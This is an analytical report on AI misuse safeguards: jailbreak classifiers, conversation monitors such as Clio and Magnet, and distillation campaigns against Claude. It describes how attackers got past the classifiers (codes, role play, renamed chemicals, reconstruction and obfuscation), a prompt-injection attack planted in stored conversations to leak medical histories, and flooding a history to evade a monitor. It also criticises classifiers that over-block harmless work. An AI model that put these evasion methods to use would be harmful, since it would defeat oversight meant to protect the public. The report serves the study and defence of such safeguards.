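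The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a more lenient system that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 jailbreaks that programs had generated from known techniques. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these attacks succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing power needed for an answer by 23.7%.

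In about 1.2% of the attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

So people spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing a system that refused almost half of all traffic, while the system with few refusals had been tested only on a fixed set of prompts, not by adaptive attackers.

The researchers also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. In their model, making a weapon takes 50 steps, and a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant's results, they assumed full answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed answers for the rest. That makes the chance of completing one step 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 falls from 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) without the classifiers to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with them. Sharma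 and colleagues call the model illustrative. It probably exaggerates the protection, because the novice gets only one try at each step, while a real attacker who fails could ask another question and try again.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude with chemical weapons classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to break it. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Successful methods included codes, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

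Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could retrain them and investigate users who kept setting them off. Lacking a grader is a real handicap for a novice, though less of one for a trained chemist. Retraining and investigation depend on Anthropic noticing the attack.

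### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still got past the first system. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and asks the model to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier doesn't receive the question, so it may mistake the answer for a recipe.

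Such disguises also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, one attack of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive poor advice. But the gap between the two lowered scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

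The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. This took 50% more computation than the first system, so they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because its flags lead only to a second check. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with using the exchange classifier alone.

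### The probe

Even a small classifier is a separate language model that has to read every word. The final system instead uses a probe for the first check. When Claude processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the extra work is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

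Training a probe to judge unfinished answers poses a problem. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them goes on to give instructions for a weapon. The training data label only whole exchanges, so the same opening appears once as harmful and once as harmless. An ordinary probe would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm. The researchers avoided this by first averaging the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not raise an alarm, and then giving each position *t* a weight in the training penalty:

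*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*)

where *z̄ₜ* is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers all positions in the exchange. If three positions have scores of −2, −1 and 4, their weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. In a harmful exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the passage that looks dangerous, and the probe can treat the opening as harmless almost without penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm takes nearly all the weight, so the probe learns to avoid it.

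In the complete system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system blocks the exchange if it is too high.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's rankings matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' rankings matched each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. These results show that the two methods catch different attacks, but because every exchange was an attempted jailbreak, they don't show whether both methods wrongly flag the same harmless requests, such as those from chemistry teachers. The researchers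 found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### How much better the second generation is

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to make each version of the system answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

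| System | Computing cost, with the first generation as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

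Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 system.

The evidence on refusals is weaker than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from those 19 or so conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the 0.05% from a month of live traffic in December 2025. When the researchers compared designs on live traffic, the older one refused 0.073%, so the reduction was about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. At 0.05%, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them, nearly all harmless if attacks are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example.

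The improvement in security is plausible but uncertain. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. If the final system had been as weak as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they are not, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

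The results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against the version with two classifiers and no probe, and found no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Testers like these could also find universal jailbreaks for the final version.

### Repairing the classifier after a new jailbreak

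If some jailbreaks will always get through, it matters how quickly a provider can learn to block them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single example. For each of six known jailbreak methods, they gave the defence one successful attack, and a language model wrote 1,000 variants that imitated it but asked for something else. They then retrained an input classifier on these variants and ordinary user questions, and set its threshold with the aim of refusing no more harmless questions than before.

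The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same methods by an average of 99.6% across three models. It cut the success rate of attacks that used altered methods, such as a different code, by 93.6%. Much of the gain came from the variants. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on the variants. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to filter out the attacks. These worked well against the known methods but lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed.

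This approach depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for instance through slower checks on stored conversations. They also point out that rapid repair suits harms that take many exchanges. If a single answer can cause a disaster, repairing the classifier afterwards is too late.

A developer can learn of a jailbreak before criminals use it through a bug bounty or a report from another company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such report and the company's response. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify weaknesses in software despite its classifiers, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report,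 the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That corresponds to Peng and colleagues' result for known methods, but Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the attack. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a side effect Peng and colleagues had tried to avoid. It is debatable whether the fix was worth the extra false alarms. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, so the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

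Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for deciding which jailbreak reports need an urgent response. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

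### Harmless work that the classifiers block

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a particular group of users. The chemical weapons classifiers of 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to refusals overall, but blocked a further 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations that Claude would have answered. If the errors were independent, someone who had twenty such conversations would have an even chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Sharma and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, which are written for specialists. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives while catching as many attacks, so part of the problem is that small models are too weak at advanced chemistry.

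The classifiers have since expanded well beyond chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 cover offensive hacking, a large part of biology, attempts to copy the model, and some work on building advanced language models. They check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. By default in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model then answers the request, and the user sees a notice. This is much less disruptive for the user than a refusal if the weaker model can do the job.

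Many users complained when Fable 5 came out. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. In nearly every session on his account, the classifier switched him to the weaker Opus 4.8 on the first message, including one where he had typed only "hello!". He reported that no files or tool results were loaded at the time. Such reports can go out of date quickly. According to *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test on harmless academic questions, Anthropic may retune the classifier without changing the model.

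Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology requests on purpose. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to tell requests for such help from ordinary ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the model for all users by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions.

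The reply is a reasonable defense of the launch. A biologist who could not use Fable 5 in June could still use the models that were available in May, and other users gained a better one. But the reply does not explain why "hello" set off the classifier, which looks like a fault. The size of the August improvement also suggests that much of the earlier blocking came from an imprecise classifier and relatively little was needed to stop weapons research. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic gives no detection rates from before and after the change. It says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

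Anthropic accepted a different complaint, about safeguards that users could not see. Fable 5 at first restricted some work on building advanced language models without telling users. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but it also keeps honest researchers from knowing when the safeguard caused a poor answer and from reporting mistakes.

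Other models now also have more precise classifiers. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's documentation, thezvi reports that the safety classifiers triggered on 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%.

A wrong block can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before any answer appears, to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. If a weaker model then answers, the user pays for that answer as well. Anthropic says it charges this way only for the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it does not state the rates.

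Professional biologists gained the least from the August update, since Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Better training data may not help them much, because a scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen as someone making a weapon, and both may ask the same question in the same words. Anthropic has therefore started a programme that verifies the identity of life scientists and gives them more permissive safeguards on some of its other models.

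## Finding misuse that no single conversation shows: Clio and monitors that keep history

Constitutional Classifiers score one exchange at a time, using rules written in advance. They can therefore miss a harmful task that a user completes through a series of harmless requests, and they help little against kinds of abuse that the rules don't cover.

A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT beforehand. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) recounts that he asked, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking directly how to build a bomb. Hunters and holidaymakers ask the same questions for harmless reasons.

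A provider can look for patterns like this by comparing many users' conversations or by following one user over time. Anthropic has built a system for each approach.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio sorts a large sample of conversations into groups without starting from a list of known harms. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary programs add simple facts like the number of turns.
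2. An encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into *k* clusters.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. They can colour the map by, for instance, how often Claude refused or how fast each cluster is growing.

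K-means starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. In doing so it reduces the quantity

Σ ‖*eᵢ* − *μᵢ*‖²

where *eᵢ* is the embedding of conversation *i* and *μᵢ* is the centre of its cluster. The analysts choose *k*, which can run to many thousands. Blacklight's fingerprints match only near-copies, but embeddings can bring together requests that express the same idea in different words.

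Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first step. At that price, the imagined service with 10 million conversations a day could analyse all of them for about $4,900 a day.

To test the grouping, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about concerning topics, such as drug manufacture and academic cheating, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude being evasive when writing and sorting these conversations. People also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

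These tests show that Clio measures common topics well, but they don't measure its recall for attacks. Each test topic had about a thousand conversations, while a real campaign might have fifty in a sample of a million. Because k-means puts every conversation into some cluster, those fifty could end up in a large cluster with a harmless title. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

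### What Anthropic found with it

Clio helped Anthropic find abuse on a larger scale. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a network of accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure to start sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of this traffic varied enough in format to get past a simple search for matching text.

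In each case, authorised staff reviewed the suspicious cluster before Anthropic acted. The company does not ban accounts automatically because of a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so Clio's precision in this work is unknown.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it does not know what to expect. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that can operate a computer desktop, then ran Clio on a large sample of that version's conversations to look for harms that its tests had missed. Before the American elections that year, it did the same with conversations about politics. Its rules forbid ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election-related activity it removed.

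Clio can also help find mistakes in existing classifiers. A model scored how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and had often missed translations of sexual content. The model's scores can also be wrong, so each disagreement is something for a person to check.

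### Summaries of summaries

Clio gives a broad view of many users. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation to look closely at a single user, and Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They built it because a single action on a computer reveals little about the user's purpose. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

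A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. The interaction itself may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, rating the level of harm and citing the interactions that support the rating. If the rating is high enough, a reviewer reads the report, then the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

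Human raters found 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were too inaccurate to judge harm, so it is important that the reviewer checks the originals. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the final harm levels but did not publish the figures.

The instructions list known harms and ask the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. This led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam. Sumers and colleagues keep the exact instructions secret because users could use them to write text meant to mislead the summariser.

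In August 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Sumers and colleagues announced in February 2025 that they were extending hierarchical summarisation to advanced hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Rereading one conversation

Both of Anthropic's systems work on stored conversations, while a sequential monitor runs during a conversation and rereads everything so far whenever a new message arrives. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) proposed one for decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. The paper's test data consist of such tasks, and people checked how each one was split.

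Pramod and colleagues turned these jobs, typically seven requests long, into full transcripts of an agent at work and compared several monitors on them. The table shows results with one open model, Gemma 4, as the monitor. The last column counts attacks that the monitor first flagged inside the harm window.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall, with at most 10% false positives | First flag inside the harm window |
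|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation; the purpose of the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Keeping history raised recall by 15 to 18 percentage points under the same limit on false positives. But the monitor that judged the requests' purpose usually raised its first flag too early, often on the user's message just before the agent did anything harmful. Some early flags are useful warnings, but others interrupt harmless preparation. When Pramod and colleagues also counted flags up to four messages before the window as well-timed, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared.

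The monitors also handled refusals poorly. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm. A provider may want to know about a failed attempt, but it would be wrong to treat the user as someone who got harmful help.

### Following a user across conversations

A user can start each step of a job in a new conversation, so a sequential monitor has no earlier steps to reread. Brown and colleagues tested monitors that keep a history for each user. They took difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse, and split each one into smaller questions. The harmless users in the test asked questions that leading models almost never refuse, but in the same fields, which makes them harder to separate from attackers than most real customers would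 be.

Judging one question at a time worked poorly. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, separated the two kinds of small question with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then tried a monitor that reads a user's most recent questions, up to about a hundred. It worked when half of them were harmful, but a user could evade it by asking many harmless questions between the harmful ones. Their better design keeps the 30 questions from the user's whole history that the trained Llama Guard ranks as most suspicious. With each new question, a second model reads these 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single questions to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a second model that can interpret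 the questions together. Where attackers are rare, even an AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a list of suspicious messages is the wrong thing to keep, because a harmless-looking fragment may become important only when the user obtains another fragment weeks later. Their detector instead records what the model has already produced for the user. Experts first break each type of attack into the capabilities it requires. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and writes a vector with a 1 for every capability they contain and a 0 for the rest. The user's record combines all the vectors:

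*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *vₙ*

If an attack needs three capabilities and a user's sessions produce 100, 000 and 010, the combined record is 110, which covers two of the three. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a preset share of the capabilities any attack needs. It ignores what users say about their purpose, since anyone can claim to be a student.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on a balanced set of 336 cases, drawn from two types of attack, failed attempts at those attacks, and ordinary public conversations. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, assuming half the cases were attacks.

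| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, of 168 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | about 95% |

Keeping any history made a large difference, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the list of 20 messages. Its advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session's messages. The copies crowded other evidence off the list and cut the list-based detector's recall from 59% to 43%. They added nothing new to Magnet's record, and its recall fell only from 73% to 66%.

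Magnet can find only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, so it cannot replace Clio's open-ended search. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker uses one account. If an attacker uses many accounts, the provider first has to link them, for instance by payment and network data.

### What a longer history costs

The more often a monitor rereads old text, the more computing it needs. If a conversation has *n* messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages instead of *n*. For 40 messages, that is 820 instead of 40. A service can avoid much of this repetition by saving the model's intermediate results. Brown and colleagues' design adds one call to the second model per question, however long the history is. Magnet reads each session once, and combining the vectors takes almost no computing.

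False alarms are a more serious drawback. In the comparison above, Magnet wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless cases, twice as many as the detector without history. If one user in 10,000 were hostile, that rate would produce nearly 500 false flags for each true one. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and counting failed attacks as harmless probably raised the rate. Even so, flags like these could be used only to select users for a closer check.

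A longer history also gives a harmless user more chances to look suspicious. Suppose 5% of an innocent biologist's questions resemble harmful ones. After 10 questions, Brown and colleagues' list of 30 would probably contain at most one of these. After 400 questions, it would contain about 20, because the list keeps the most suspicious questions and drops the rest. In their experiments, adding harmless questions considerably raised the false positive rate for every classifier.

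Magnet's records have a similar weakness because they never shrink. If each harmless session has a probability *p* of adding a given capability, and an attack requires *k* of them, the chance that an innocent user has them all after *n* sessions is

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ᵏ

assuming that the capabilities appear independently. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 3, this is about 0.1% after 10 sessions, 25% after 100 and 86% after 300. A web developer who builds login pages and sends automated emails for a living would get there sooner. Isak and Dressman tested the effect of adding harmless sessions to attacks, which does not measure this risk for innocent users with long histories. Letting old entries expire would reduce it, but would also help attackers who work slowly.

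### Who keeps the conversations

Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or has a legal duty to keep them.

Only a few authorised staff may open individual conversations, for purposes such as enforcing the company's rules. Other employees can see Clio's clusters, which pass through further privacy checks. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then removes cluster descriptions that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the originals contained details that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to 1.5% after the first summary, and an automated check found none in the final descriptions.

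For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and can trace results to individual accounts. It has to do this because a small cluster may be the network it is looking for. A limit on who may see the results protects users instead, and the same limit applies to the summaries in hierarchical summarisation.

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Clio skips trusted organisations with such contracts even in safety investigations, which leaves mainly the real-time classifiers to detect misuse in their traffic.

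Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies data retention by the need to connect events across time and accounts. The experiments with Magnet and with Brown and colleagues' monitor support this, but none tests whether 30 days is the right retention period. Anthropic also says it never trains on business customers' data without explicit permission.

The first argument against retention is that a provider has to store a large amount of harmless material. The imagined service would hold 300 million conversations at any time, and at the 10% rate in Tamkin and colleagues' sample, 30 million of them would contain identifying details. Thieves could steal the stored conversations, or a court could order the provider to hand some of them over. Each false alarm may also lead a stranger to read an innocent person's conversations.

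Even Clio's summaries can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, filled with invented medical conversations and real public ones. They planted conversations containing instructions to Clio's models, and in up to 65% of cases the published descriptions then revealed the target's medical history. They needed to know only the target's age, gender and one symptom.

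On the live service, an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Outside testers it brought in for the 2026 pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that a researcher with access to the results, or an acquaintance of that researcher, might plant conversations to expose somebody.

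Differential privacy would give a stronger guarantee by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions. It would also be of little use for enforcement, which aims to identify the individual whose behaviour stands out.

Providers are instead trying to change who holds the text. Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default, but from autumn 2026 it is gradually introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents this as a reversal, which overstates the change. OpenAI was testing its version, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data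 logs* (2026).

Both designs still require the provider's software to read the text, so they protect customers more from the provider's staff than from its software. Separate storage could also make it harder to detect a campaign that spreads its requests over several customers, unless the software can compare its findings across the separate stores.

A provider could also delete the text and keep only a record like Magnet's, which takes a few bytes and reveals much less about the user. But then a reviewer could not check whether a flag was correct, and a customer who appealed a ban would have no conversation to cite.

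## Campaigns to copy Claude and GPT models through thousands of accounts

A monitor that follows one user loses track of an attacker who switches accounts. People who want to copy a model have a strong reason to use many accounts, because they need very many answers and the provider will ban any account it catches. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described several such campaigns, some of which used thousands of accounts at once.

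### When distillation is legitimate

Distillation means training one model, the student, on data produced by another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgements about which answers are better. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A model's owner can also allow others to distil it. In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's outputs for training without the owner's permission.

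The owner then loses part of a lead that was expensive to build. The companies also object on safety grounds, saying that a student can pick up the teacher's skills without its refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, gives the example of a student that helps with cyberattacks its teacher would have refused to support.

It is less clear how much a student model gains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. A laboratory without its own training process for a skill can improve a great deal by quickly collecting data from the best model at that skill. But the article describes most distillation as fairly benign work, such as using a model to clean up and refine existing text.

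Some critics see a double standard. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* points out that Anthropic trained its own models on copyrighted material and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated authors' works. This criticism, even if fair, does not settle whether the campaigns took place.

### Three laboratories in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It attributed about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

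MiniMax and Moonshot collected examples of programming and tool use, among other things. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against marking schemes. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. In other requests, DeepSeek asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to teach its own models to steer away from forbidden topics.

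Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories accessed it through resellers. The resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts, some opened with Anthropic and some on cloud platforms, and spread their customers' requests across these accounts. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

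This mixing makes the figure of 24,000 accounts harder to interpret. A single reseller account might carry requests from both a laboratory and a student writing an essay. Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts served only the laboratories.

### Linking accounts and naming a company

One type of prompt in the February campaigns asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic recognised an attack because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work among them.

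One match between two accounts proves little, but several matches can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an investigator has one confirmed hostile account and compares another account with it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the two belong to the same campaign are

final odds = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …

where each *L* is how many times more common a particular match is within a campaign than between unrelated accounts. Take some invented figures. The starting odds are 1 to 10,000, a shared prompt template is 50 times more common within a campaign, and coordinated timing is 10 times more common. Together these raise the odds only to 1 to 20. If the accounts also share a payment method, and this is 400 times more common within a campaign, the odds become 20 to 1, or about 95%.

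The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, and for a reseller's customers they are not. The customers may share a payment method, a network address and a pattern of timing, all because the reseller's software sends their requests. These links are good evidence that one operator runs the accounts, which is enough to ban a reseller, but they show little about what each customer wanted.

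Investigators need other evidence to name the company behind a cluster. Anthropic cites network addresses, traces of shared infrastructure, and request metadata (the technical information sent with a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched that company's public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

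Timing is weak evidence on its own, because many ordinary customers switch to a new model on the day it is released, and an AI laboratory is nearly always preparing some product. A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot judge how close the match was.

Even a correct match does not show what the traffic was for. Staff at AI laboratories write software, and they may use Claude to do it. MiniMax did this, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. This use breaches Anthropic's regional restrictions, but it isn't distillation.

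Anthropic can ban a cluster of accounts without knowing who runs it. It needs to identify the operator only when it publicly accuses a company. The methods it uses to do so also work on other people, and a commenter quoted by PC Gamer said Anthropic had in effect announced that it could easily identify its users.

### Seven laboratories in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and its last chapter is about distillation. By then Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

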